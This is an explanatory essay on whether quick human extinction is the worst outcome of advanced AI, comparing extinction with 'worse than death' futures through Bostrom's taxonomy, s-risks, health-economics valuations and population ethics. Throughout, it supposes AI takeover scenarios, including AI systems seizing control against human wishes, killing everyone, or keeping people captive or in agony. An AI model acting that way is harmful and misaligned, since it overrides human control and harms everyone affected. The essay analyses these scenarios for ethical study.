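# Is quick human extinction the worst outcome of advanced AI? The case that some futures are worse than death

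## Extinction, existential catastrophe and outcomes worse than extinction

An outcome worse than extinction is a future that is worse overall than one in which humans quickly die out. The idea comes up mostly in debates about advanced artificial intelligence. People who worry about AI often have in mind an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control of the world against human wishes, and many of them treat everyone's death as the worst way a takeover could end. Some writers disagree because they think an AI could keep people alive in misery or fill the universe with suffering minds. A few of them conclude that if humans are going to lose control anyway, a fast death might be the least bad result.

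The disagreement is hard to follow partly because the field's main term, existential catastrophe, covers extinction and many other outcomes, some much better than extinction and some much worse. The term "human extinction" can also mislead, because it means only that all humans die and leave no human descendants. AI systems or animals could remain, and how they fare may matter a great deal.

### Yudkowsky's benchmark

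Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, used quick extinction as a benchmark in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 entry in the online reference Arbital. He defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk that an AI brings about a "fate worse than death", an outcome worse than "quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips". If such an outcome occurs, it is a hyperexistential catastrophe. The paperclips are the field's stock example of a pointless goal, which an AI might pursue by using up all the matter it can reach, including people, without any malice towards them.

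The word "quickly" matters because extinction can happen in very different ways. An AI might kill everyone in their sleep within a minute, or it might take over the farmland and power stations and leave people to starve over ten years. Both end in human extinction and the same future for the universe afterwards, but the famine adds a decade of hunger, grief and fear for billions of people. So a slow extinction can be worse than the benchmark. If one compared a miserable survival with extinction in general, the answer would depend on which kind of extinction one had in mind.

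The paperclips matter for a similar reason, because they have no value but cannot suffer. If an AI painlessly killed everyone and then built a trillion suffering minds to run its factories, the outcome would still be a fate worse than death by Yudkowsky's standard. The benchmark is therefore quick extinction followed by a future with nothing good or bad in it. Which lives and worlds fall below it depends on where one sets the zero point, the level at which a life or a world is neither better nor worse than none.

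Yudkowsky expected few AI designs to lead to outcomes worse than extinction. In the Arbital entry, he argued that most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill us, whereas a hyperexistential catastrophe would require an AI that singles out very bad states in particular. He was not certain of this, adding "we sure hope so", and he wanted designers to stay well away from any system that could single out such states.

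### What Bostrom's definition puts together

Yudkowsky's term builds on an older one, "existential risk". Most of the field still starts from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies the term to any risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom sorted risks on two axes, scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a disaster reaches, whether one person, a region or group, or everyone. Intensity is how badly it harms each of them, and in 2002 it had only two values, endurable and terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. "Terminal" already covered more than death. For a single person, Bostrom's examples included a lifetime prison sentence and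 permanent severe brain injury, since these also ruin a person's chances of living the life they aspire to.

Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* redrew the grid with finer steps. Scope now went up to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations. Severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which meant death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An existential risk has to be at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. The severity axis also has a bracketed label, "hellish", beyond crushing.

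Bostrom explained the label in an endnote. On some theories of value there are states much worse than death, such as horrible incurable diseases, so one could in principle extend the axis to include them. The rest of the paper doesn't use this extension. The field's best-known chart of the gravest risks therefore has a column for outcomes worse than death, but the column is empty. And because an existential risk need only be *at least* crushing, a hellish future and a painless extinction fall in the same region of the chart.

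The 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

- **Human extinction**, before humanity has reached technological maturity (roughly, the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve).
- **Permanent stagnation**, where humanity survives and never gets that far.
- **Flawed realisation**, where humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put it right. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines with no consciousness, and so with nobody there to enjoy the wealth.
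- **Subsequent ruination**, where a good start later goes permanently bad.

Futures full of suffering have no class of their own. They count as flawed realisation because they trivially contain only a small part of the good that was possible. An example Bostrom gave in 2002 shows how odd this is. He imagined a person whose mind has been copied into a computer becoming superintelligent and shaping the world to suit one set of selfish preferences. He wrote that in the worst case such a world would be "worse than worthless", but he still classed it among the "shrieks", his name at the time for futures that achieve only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.

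An existential catastrophe is, roughly, a future worth at most a small fraction of the best future within reach, where nobody can repair the loss. A future is worse than extinction when its value is below that of quick extinction followed by nothing. Suppose the best future within reach has a value of 100, quick extinction has a value of 0, and anything under 10 counts as a drastic loss. If the loss can't be repaired, futures at 5, 0 and −1,000 are all existential catastrophes, although the one at 5 is better than extinction and the one at −1,000 is far worse.

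The numbers are invented, and the translation is loose because Bostrom wrote about lost potential, not value achieved. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. The two measures still differ on either definition.

In 2002, Bostrom said that if it were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary disappearance should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he had dropped this exception and counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if it was fairly benign under some theory of value. He also allowed that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. The claim that a fast death might be the least bad result has the same logic, though he did not apply it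 to AI in that work.

The grouping also affects choices. In the same paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose two AI projects each have a 90 per cent chance of an OK outcome, but everyone dies at once if Alpha fails, and everyone lives for ever under torture if Beta fails. Maxipok ranks the projects equal, and I doubt that anyone would. Bostrom did say that the rule has no absolute validity, so the example shows a limit of the rule more than it refutes it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, rejects maxipok on the broader grounds that many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value, even for people who prioritise the far future.

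### Suffering risks

In 2016 two researchers at the Foundational Research Institute, which concentrates on preventing future suffering, objected that Bostrom's definition of existential risk groups events that cause vast suffering with events that merely end humanity or leave its potential unfulfilled. They argued that many value systems would agree that extinction is not the worst possible outcome. They also noticed that people kept using "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, and so left the quality of the future out of the discussion. They wanted a separate category for suffering risks, or s-risks.

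Their colleague Max Daniel explained the category to newcomers in a conference talk the following year, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), which gives two slightly different definitions. The first, shared with the 2016 article, covers events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the suffering already expected in the future. The second, Daniel's own suggestion, covers severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. A space colony containing a thousand times the suffering of Earth's whole history would plainly be an s-risk under the second definition. But if one already expects the future to hold a billion times as much suffering as the past, the colony adds a millionth to the total and may not count under the first. The second definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require a forecast of all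 other future suffering, and this report uses "s-risk" in that sense from here on.

Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks, placing them at the far end of both of Bostrom's axes, scope and severity. An s-risk threatens all sentient life in the universe, not just future humans. It also takes away everything valuable and adds things we would want to avoid no matter what, which in effect fills the severity column that Bostrom had left blank. To illustrate this severity for a single victim, Daniel compared a fatal car crash with being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape. His real example was chickens in battery cages, whose lives, he said, we commonly think are so bad that it is better not to bring them into existence.

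The claim is less bold than it sounds, since Daniel *defined* s-risks as having the largest possible scope and severity. He added that "worst" does not mean "top priority", because priority also depends on how probable a risk is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already working on it. He argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published later by the same organisation under its new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is more cautious, describing the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction.

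Daniel's other qualification is that some s-risks may not be existential risks. He imagines a quarter of the universe filled with suffering and three quarters filled with happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could call this the fulfilment of humanity's potential. The 2016 article has a more lopsided example, a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. There would be an immense amount of misery even with only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

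S-risks also differ from risks of outcomes worse than extinction. Someone who thinks the happiness in Daniel's divided universe outweighs the suffering will prefer that universe to extinction, although it counts as an s-risk. Conversely, if an AI killed nearly everyone at once, kept a few thousand people in agony for a century and then let them die, the outcome would be worse than quick extinction on almost any view, because it adds a century of agony, but the suffering would be on far too small a scale to count as an s-risk.

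### Five cases

Two questions, then, can be put to any bad future: whether it is an existential catastrophe, and whether it is worse than quick extinction.

| Case | Existential catastrophe? | Worse than quick extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Yes | No: it is the benchmark |
| Comfortable human zoo | Yes | Probably not |
| Permanent tyranny | Yes | Depends on the lives people lead under it |
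| Vast numbers of suffering digital minds | Usually | Yes, unless enough good outweighs the suffering |
| Terrible but temporary war | No | No, on most views |

The table's "yes" for painless extinction assumes that nothing of value follows. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than our biological species, so the replacement of humans by successors with good lives would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe under his definition.

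In the zoo scenario, AI systems keep people fed, healthy and entertained, but people never again have any say over their future. Humanity loses about as much of its potential as it would in extinction. But if people enjoy their lives, it is hard to see why they would be better off dead. This is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe that is better than extinction. Someone who thinks freedom matters more than comfort might disagree, but they would have to argue that a pleasant captive life is worse than no life, which is a much stronger claim than saying it is worse than a free life.

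Tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, and Bostrom included a stable, repressive world government in his 2002 list of existential risks. That classification doesn't establish whether it is worse than extinction. A regime that censors books forever and one that runs torture camps forever would both be existential catastrophes, but there is a strong case for calling only the second worse than extinction.

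Digital minds are computer programs that have experiences, if such programs are possible (Daniel thought most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it). A future with vast numbers of them in agony and little else is an existential catastrophe and worse than extinction. Humans might also be extinct in it. Daniel pointed out that an AI with the goal of making paperclips could run simulations of conscious beings for research, or create "worker" programs that learn through pain, without valuing suffering for its own sake. If he is right, the paperclip future in Yudkowsky's benchmark might contain more suffering than the benchmark allows. The table includes "usually" because of mixed futures like the quarter and three quarters.

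The war is the case most likely to offend people. In 2002 Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He said that they would be extremely horrible, and that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, still criticises the threshold as callous. It also argues, using Bostrom's own wording, that genocide looks like a permanent curtailment of human potential, because the people who commit it seek to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good. The argument has some force against a definition that depends so heavily on "permanently", but less against the distinction itself, because a world that can recover differs from one that can't, however many people the war has killed.

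Whether such a war is worse than quick extinction depends on what one counts. Someone who dies in it after years of torture might well have been better off dying instantly at the start. Most views also count the survivors and later generations, and if their lives go reasonably well, the war is much better than extinction. On a view that counts only suffering, the war is worse than painless extinction, which involves almost no suffering, even though the war is not an existential catastrophe.

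## When a life or a world is worse than none

Whether a bad future is worse than extinction depends on where the zero point lies, and it is easier to look for that point first in a single life and then in a whole world. People fairly often call lives "worse than death", especially in hospitals, but they can mean at least three different things.

### Three tests for one life

In the plainest sense, a life is worse than none when the rest of it contains more bad than good. Anyone with enough information can apply this test, including a doctor or a relative, and the person living the life may disagree with them. Fiester's *Surrogate Wars*, an article on conflicts between hospital staff and the people who make decisions for patients, calls such a life a "value-negative existence". The term describes a health professional's judgement that a patient's existence involves more pain and suffering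 than any benefit that could come from continuing it.

Whether someone is better off dying depends only on the rest of their life, because their past is the same either way. Someone with forty happy years behind them and one year of agony ahead has a good life overall, but they may still be better off dying now. An AI takeover could put everyone alive at the time in this position. For people born afterwards, the whole life counts, because all of it comes after the takeover.

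A second meaning is that the person would prefer death, which is the test health economists rely on. *Time trade-off* describes the procedure most researchers use to value very bad states of health. An interviewer asks people to choose between immediate death and a fixed number of years in the state. If they choose death, the researchers treat the state as worse than death, at least when it lasts that long. The length of time matters because many people would put up with a week of terrible pain but not with ten years of it.

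In the strictest sense, a life is worse than none if the person would rather be unconscious for every part of it that remains. Suppose a perfect anaesthetic could blot out an hour and had no effect outside that hour. Most people would take it during an operation, and we can't infer anything from that about their lives as a whole. But someone who would take it for every hour they had left has nothing left in their life that they want to be awake for. This unconsciousness test also excludes some reasons for refusing death that have little to do with how life feels, such as fear of dying or a religious duty to go on.

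The tests often agree, but they can give different results when a life has both good and bad parts. If a captor tortures someone for one hour a day and leaves them in peace for the rest, the torture might outweigh everything else, which would put the life below zero on the balance test. But the victim would still want to be awake for some of the quiet hours, so the life isn't below zero on the unconsciousness test.

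False hope causes more trouble for the preference test. Take a prisoner in constant pain whose guards promise every spring to release him in the autumn, and never do. He wants to live because he expects decades of freedom. His life is therefore better than death by the preference test, but worse by the balance test, since he will never be freed and would happily sleep through every hour until the autumn. One could repair the preference test by considering what he would want if he knew the truth. That seems right to most people who hear the example, but it gives up the test's main advantage, that we can find out the answer by asking him.

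Because people adapt, the answer depends on when someone asks. A woman might say at thirty that she would rather die than lose the use of her legs, lose it in an accident at forty, and be enjoying her life again at forty-two. On the balance test, she was wrong at thirty. The preference test gives one result before the accident and the opposite result after it.

Adaptation can also be bleaker, as when a captive learns to want very little and feels grateful for a blanket. If welfare depends only on how life feels, that gratitude is a small but real good. If welfare also includes freedom and friendship, the captive's life may be much worse than the captive thinks. An AI that could alter brains might remove a victim's wish to die but leave the pain. The preference test would then be useless, and the unconsciousness test might be too, because it also depends on what the victim wants.

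People can also prefer death when their own experience would be bearable. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, interviewed 28 people in three regions of Ghana about health states worse than death. The states involved poor mobility, anxiety or depression, and pain, but one reason for preferring death was to avoid the financial burden on themselves and their families. Cheaper treatment would weaken that reason without easing anyone's pain. Catherine Auriemma, a critical care doctor, found something similar among 29 seriously ill older adults, in a study discussed on the podcast SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022). The states they rated equal to or worse than death most often involved being a burden on loved ones and being unable to keep up human connections.

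If only experience counts, a life in a permanent vegetative state has a value of zero, since the patient feels nothing good or bad. Yet in several studies cited in *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients*, people, including some doctors, regarded the vegetative state as worse than death. The article warns against taking such answers literally, because people who call a state worse than death may not mean that the patient would rather be dead. Some of the answers may be about dignity, money or the family rather than suffering, which makes it hard to apply the survey results to AI.

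### "Everyone wishes they were dead"

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control a superintelligent AI indefinitely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says existential risk is where everyone is dead, and suffering risk (s-risk) is where "everyone wishes they were dead", which applies the preference test to the whole human race.

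It fits his main example well, in which a malevolent person wants to torture all humans for as long as possible and science has stopped people from ageing. Torture today often ends when the victim dies, but Yampolskiy points out that a system with a better understanding of human biology could remove that limit. The victims' lives would be below zero on all three tests, and they would wish to die but be unable to.

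The phrase leaves out a lot as a general account of s-risks. An s-risk need not involve everyone suffering, and the victims might include creatures that cannot wish for death. A hen in a battery cage presumably has no idea of death as a way out, and a simple digital mind might not either. The phrase also wouldn't cover captives with false hope, however badly off they were.

The phrase is also too broad. A few thousand miserable survivors of an AI takeover might all wish they were dead, but their suffering would be too small in scale to count as an s-risk. People might also wish they were dead because AI systems did all the jobs and left them without a sense of purpose. Yampolskiy calls this "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, and puts it in a separate category. He treats a future in which AI systems keep people safe, "like animals in a zoo", as separate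 from both. The phrase was a remark in a conversation, and it works as a description of the worst case, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a less extreme future is better or worse than extinction.

### How health economists measure states worse than death

Health economists need a definite zero point because they compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in poorer health as less than a year in full health. *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, explains that the scale sets full health at 1 and dead at 0 by convention, so any state worse than dead must have a negative value. The zero means that the dead gain no more years, good or bad, not that dying is harmless.

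The usual way to find the values is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of ill health and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If the answer is seven, the state has a value of 7/10, or 0.7. The method can't produce values below zero because nobody can live for a negative number of years. Early attempts to solve this problem often produced extremely negative values, which researchers then rescaled so that none fell below −1, using rules that Janssen, Oppe and colleagues call arbitrary in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (2013).

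Janssen and colleagues tested a different solution on 121 people in Rotterdam. When someone would give up all ten healthy years to avoid ten years in a state, the interviewer adds ten years of full health, the "lead time", before the bad years begin. The person now compares two lives:

- **Life A** is some number of years in full health, up to ten, and then death.
- **Life B** is ten years in full health, then ten years in the bad state, and then death.

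Suppose the person thinks Life B is as good as four healthy years. The healthy decade in Life B is worth 10, so the bad decade must have taken away 6. Spread over ten years, this gives the state a value of (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6, so each year in it cancels a little over seven months of full health.

The lowest possible answer is zero healthy years, meaning the person would rather die today than live through Life B. This gives (0 − 10)/10 = −1, the lowest value the design can record. Someone who would give up thirty healthy years to avoid the bad decade gets the same score as someone who would give up exactly ten. To record a value of −1,000 for a ten-year spell, the interviewer would have to offer ten thousand years of good health before it.

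The floor of −1 affects real answers. One of the Rotterdam states combined extreme pain, extreme anxiety or depression, and being unable to walk or do one's usual activities. Its average value was −0.104, but answers clustered at 0, which means as bad as being dead, and at −1. The people at −1 might have gone lower if they could. In an earlier experiment with ten healthy years followed by only five bad ones, the scale went down to −2, and 11 per cent of respondents put the same state below −1.

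The numbers have other weaknesses. The calculation assumes that ten healthy years are worth the same whatever comes after them. But someone who knew that ten years of agony were coming might spend the healthy years in dread, and then the −0.6 would partly measure the dread. Earlier studies also found that people gave up more time when researchers offered them a longer lead time, so the answers depend partly on the set-up. Sixty per cent of the people in Rotterdam said they found it hard to pick the point where the two lives were equal.

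### How far below zero the official values go

The best-known questionnaire for this work, the EQ-5D-5L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with five levels of severity for each, making 3,125 possible health states. A "value set" gives each state a number based on the public's preferences. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that countries have their own value sets because people's views of health vary between cultures. NICE assesses whether treatments are good value for the UK's National Health Service.

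The current British values come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026), which used the composite method from Rotterdam in interviews with 1,200 adults. The worst state the questionnaire can describe, with the most severe problems in all five areas, has a value of −0.567, so a year in it cancels just under seven months of full health. The British values from the 1990s, which used an older questionnaire with three levels of severity, had a similar minimum of −0.594.

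That isn't much, but there are reasons not to read it as a limit on how bad life can get. The figure is a modelled average from interviews that allowed no score below −1. The questionnaire is also about illness, and doesn't cover captivity or a tormentor who looks for new ways to hurt someone.

Small changes in method can greatly change the value given to the worst health state. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared the new British values with a set other researchers published for England in 2018. The English set put the worst state at −0.285, only half as far below zero as the British set did. Independent reviewers had criticised the interviews and modelling behind the English set, and NICE never recommended it. In the United States, *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health* reports that 19.8 per cent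 of all states are worse than dead under the American five-level values, against 4.1 per cent under the three-level version.

The situation people imagine also matters. *Does context matter?* reports an experiment in which respondents chose between health states, some of them after reading that the patient had three months to live and little support. Without that information, 12.2 per cent of states came out worse than dead in Britain, 5.3 per cent in Ireland and 15.5 per cent in Australia. With it, the shares for the same states rose to 24.6, 14.7 and 32.5 per cent.

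NICE tried the new British values on 39 past decisions about medicines. Changing the values alone lowered the cost of gaining one QALY by a median of 12 per cent for cancer drugs, and raised it by a median of 59 per cent for drugs that improve the lives of people with other conditions without lengthening them.

Cheng and colleagues applied the new values to a 2017 survey of 7,169 adults in England and found that 1.2 per cent scored below zero. The survey covered only private households, so it missed people in care homes, some of whom are probably among the worst off.

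### What patients think of their own lives

A negative score doesn't show that the person would rather be dead, because the values come from members of the public who are mostly imagining the state. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, compared the scores with what people thought of their own lives. They surveyed 10,000 people aged 65 and over in two Swedish towns and got about 6,600 usable replies. By the older British values, 115 people were in states worse than dead. But about 45 per cent of them described themselves as happy or fairly happy, and 46 per cent called their lives at least quite satisfactory. On another question, fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied.

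Bernfort and colleagues thought that people in poor health tend to cope with it, and that the public doesn't foresee this. But their postal questionnaire had no question about whether people would rather be dead, and those in the worst condition were probably less likely to fill it in. More than half of the 115 said they were *not* happy. Even so, if the scores were accurate, it would be strange for nearly half of these people to be content.

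Hospital patients can be just as pessimistic about states they haven't experienced. In a 2016 study, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern surveyed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania who were aged 60 or over and had serious illnesses, such as advanced cancer or heart failure. The patients rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

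According to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*, more than half of respondents rated bowel and bladder incontinence as worse than death, and more than half said the same about depending on a breathing machine. Being unable to get out of bed, being confused all the time, living on a feeding tube and needing constant care were each equal to or worse than death for more than half. But over three-quarters thought moderate pain all the time was better than death, and fewer than 5 per cent rated being in a wheelchair as worse than death.

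In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin cautioned that most of the patients were not in the conditions they were rating, and that people are poor at predicting how they will feel. Each question also named a single problem, which encourages people to focus on it and forget the rest of life. Someone who hears the word "incontinence" may picture general decline, or may forget that an incontinent person can still see friends.

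A standard argument for using the public's values anyway is that taxpayers fund health care, so their preferences should guide it. Whatever its merits in health policy, this argument doesn't apply to whether a life under AI rule would be worth living for the person living it. People living that life are better judges of that, although false hope and lowered expectations can distort their judgment. So we should be wary when a comfortable person says they would rather die than live without freedom or useful work.

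The evidence for adaptation is much weaker in the worst cases. It comes from people with illnesses and disabilities, many of whom have families, painkillers and good days. Nobody has surveyed people in endless torture, and a torturer who understood adaptation could work against it. Adaptation makes many lives worth living that otherwise wouldn't be, but that is no reason to think it would do so for all of them.

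### From a life to a world

No one lives all the lives in a world, so no one can say from experience whether that world is worse than none. We have to judge it by the individual lives in it, which could make it worse than an empty world in several ways. To illustrate with invented numbers, a good life might be worth 5, no life 0, and a life of unbearable suffering −1,000.

In the simplest case, every life is below zero, as in a world of ten billion people at −5 each. On almost any ethical view in which welfare matters, this world is worse than an empty one, since nobody in it has a life worth living. One could deny this only by holding that something else, such as knowledge or art, is valuable enough to make up for all of those lives.

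Total welfare can also be below zero even when most lives are good. Suppose six billion people have a welfare of 5 and four billion have a welfare of −10. The good lives add up to 30 billion and the bad ones to −40 billion, so the total is −10 billion. On the total view, which ranks worlds by the sum of welfare, this world is worse than an empty one. The average view, which ranks worlds by welfare per person, gives the same result if we count an empty world as zero, because the average is negative whenever the total is. Someone who judged the world only by how many people were glad to be alive would disagree.

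The hardest case is a world with some unbearable lives among many good ones. Imagine ten billion people at 5 and a million at −1,000. The total is 50 billion minus 1 billion, or 49 billion, so the total and average views both rank it far above an empty world. Several other views don't:

- If only suffering counts, the world is worse than an empty one, but so is any world where one person has a headache.
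- If some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it, the million unbearable lives settle the matter. Headaches don't.
- If suffering has more weight than happiness without being beyond compensation, the result depends on the exchange rate. At a hundred to one, the total becomes −50 billion.

Another view starts from the common belief that we have a strong reason not to create a child who would live in agony, but no similar reason to create a child just because the child would be happy. If this is right, miserable lives count against creating a future population and happy lives don't count in favour, so a future in which some people are miserable is worse than an empty one, however many others are happy.

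But on this view, extinction differs from a world that was always empty, because the people alive today already exist. Their good years still count, and killing them would take those years away. Someone who holds the view could think a mixed future is worse than an empty universe and still object to everyone's death as a way of avoiding it.

On critical-level views, a world can be worse than nothing even if nobody in it would be better off dead. Adding a life improves the world only if that life's welfare is above some positive level. If the level is 2, a world of ten billion people at 1 has a value of −10 billion, because each person falls short by 1. These views avoid the conclusion that a large enough population of barely tolerable lives is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. The drawback is that they rank the world of ten billion below an empty one, even though everyone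 in it has a life worth living.

### Counting animals

These sums leave out animals. Adding a hundred billion farm animals with lives at −1 to a world of ten billion people at 5 lowers the total from 50 billion to −50 billion. On the total view, that world is worse than nothing, even though every human in it has a good life. To reject this result, one has to argue that the animals' lives are better than −1, or that their suffering counts for less than the same amount of human suffering.

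Wild animals are much more numerous, and it is much harder to say how their lives go. Many species have far more young than can survive, and most of the young soon starve or are eaten. Some people conclude that nature contains more suffering than happiness. They may be right, but a fish that dies an hour after hatching may feel very little, and nobody knows how to weigh its hour against an adult's years of life. Anyone who counts all animals equally has to admit they don't know whether the world today is above or below zero.

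The death of all humans needn't leave the world empty. Farming would end, with many of the animals in sheds dying of thirst or hunger, but wild animals would go on living. If their lives are bad on the whole, an AI that killed only humans would leave a world worse than an empty one, and an AI that turned the whole planet into paperclips would leave a better one. The paperclip outcome is the worse of the two if wild animals' lives are good on the whole. Counting only humans would avoid the problem, but that is hard to defend for someone who worries about suffering in digital minds, which are not human either.

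## What is bad about a quick extinction

People often call dying in one's sleep a good way to go without meaning that it was good that the person died. This difference is easy to forget when quick extinction is the benchmark for worse futures, because "quick" sounds close to "harmless".

### Five harms

Suppose an AI kills everyone on Earth within a second, before anyone notices. Nobody feels pain or terror, or has to watch everyone else die. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) points out that people get through bad times by telling each other it isn't the end of the world, and that people facing extinction would lose this comfort. An instant death spares them that despair too, but four other harms remain.

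Even a quick extinction would take away the rest of everyone's life. If the average person has forty years left, eight billion deaths would take away 320 billion years of life. If a surgeon painlessly killed a healthy patient under anaesthetic, almost everyone would think the patient had lost a great deal, even though she never found out. The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies, because the dead no longer exist and so can't be badly off, but few people accept this in cases like the patient's.

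The people who would have been born later never exist, and nobody makes the discoveries or writes the books that they would have. Philosophers disagree about whether this harms anyone, and much of the argument about extinction depends on the answer.

The end of shared projects is a separate loss because it affects things people already care about. A scientist may spend her career on a disease she doesn't expect anyone to cure in her lifetime, because she trusts others to continue the work. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last. If he is right, extinction would frustrate wishes people have now. The dead may also lose something. Günther Anders, who wrote about the atom bomb, thought extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, since nobody would be left to remember them.

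Finally, killing people is wrong as well as harmful. Killing a man who has an hour to live takes very little time from him, but it is still murder. An AI might not be capable of doing wrong, any more than an avalanche is. In that case the blame would fall on the people who built it, if they knew the danger and went ahead without everyone else's consent.

Most people seem to agree that pain is only part of the problem. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports three surveys, two American and one Chinese, in which 66 to 70 per cent of participants thought human extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 6 to 10 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. On average, participants thought even a painless extinction would be bad, though less bad than a painful one. Besides the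 pain of dying, the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress and the failure of our duty to protect future generations.

### Torres's three families of view

Torres sorts the philosophical positions by applying them to one scenario. A superintelligent AI manipulates the world in ways no human could understand, and everyone on Earth dies over a week. The AI then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own purposes. Torres doubts this will happen and uses the scenario only to ask what would be bad about it.

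The classification depends on a distinction between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows, which is like the difference between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. People disagree about whether Being Extinct is also bad.

On **equivalence views**, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it happens. A catastrophe that kills everyone is worse than one that kills fewer people only because more people die. Jan Narveson defended this kind of view. He thought there would be nothing bad about everyone freely deciding not to have children, and so no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. If an extinction did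 nothing to living people against their will, none of them would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks an AI catastrophe would be unimaginably terrible because of the suffering and deaths.

On **further-loss views**, Being Extinct is bad in its own right. Some people who hold them count the happy lives that extinction would prevent. The astronomer Carl Sagan made an early estimate of that number. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last another ten million years, with a constant population and 100-year lifespans. That makes 100,000 consecutive lifetimes, which at the population of about five billion in Sagan's day gives 500 trillion people. Estimates that include digital people in space go up to at least 10⁵⁸. On other further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad because science and art have ended,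 or because the universe may have lost its only beings able to tell right from wrong.

On **pro-extinctionist views**, Being Extinct is better than carrying on. Some people hold this because they think life is bad by its nature, some because they think it happens to contain too much misery, and some because they think humans do too much damage to the rest of nature. But most of them oppose killing anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". In Torres's scenario, most pro-extinctionists would think the week of deaths was dreadful but the world was better afterwards.

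### Parfit's three outcomes

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red than dead", meaning whether living under communist rule would be better than dying in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this question was too narrow, mainly because it ignored how a nuclear war would affect future generations.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) showed how much difference future generations could make by asking readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger gap between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believed the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

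Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He was comparing futures, not just deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, and killing the remaining 80 million adds only about 1 per cent to the toll. But it also prevents those survivors from having descendants, who could live for as long as the Earth is habitable. That will be at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began about 5,000 years ago. If we shrink the billion years to a single day, the history of civilisation so far takes less than half a second.

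The argument assumes that the survivors would recover. Torres cites estimates that a population needs at least 150 to 40,000 people to sustain itself, so there would probably be enough survivors to avoid dying out. It is harder to say whether they would rebuild science and cities. If they didn't, the difference in how bad the two wars are would be smaller.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness that extinction would prevent. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would point out that the highest achievements in these areas are probably still to come.

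The main reply is that people who never exist can't lose anything. When a couple decide not to have a third child, they don't deprive a child of a life, because there is no such child. If this is also true of the trillions of people who might have lived, killing the last 80 million people is as bad as killing any other 80 million. The difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is then 99 times as large as the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

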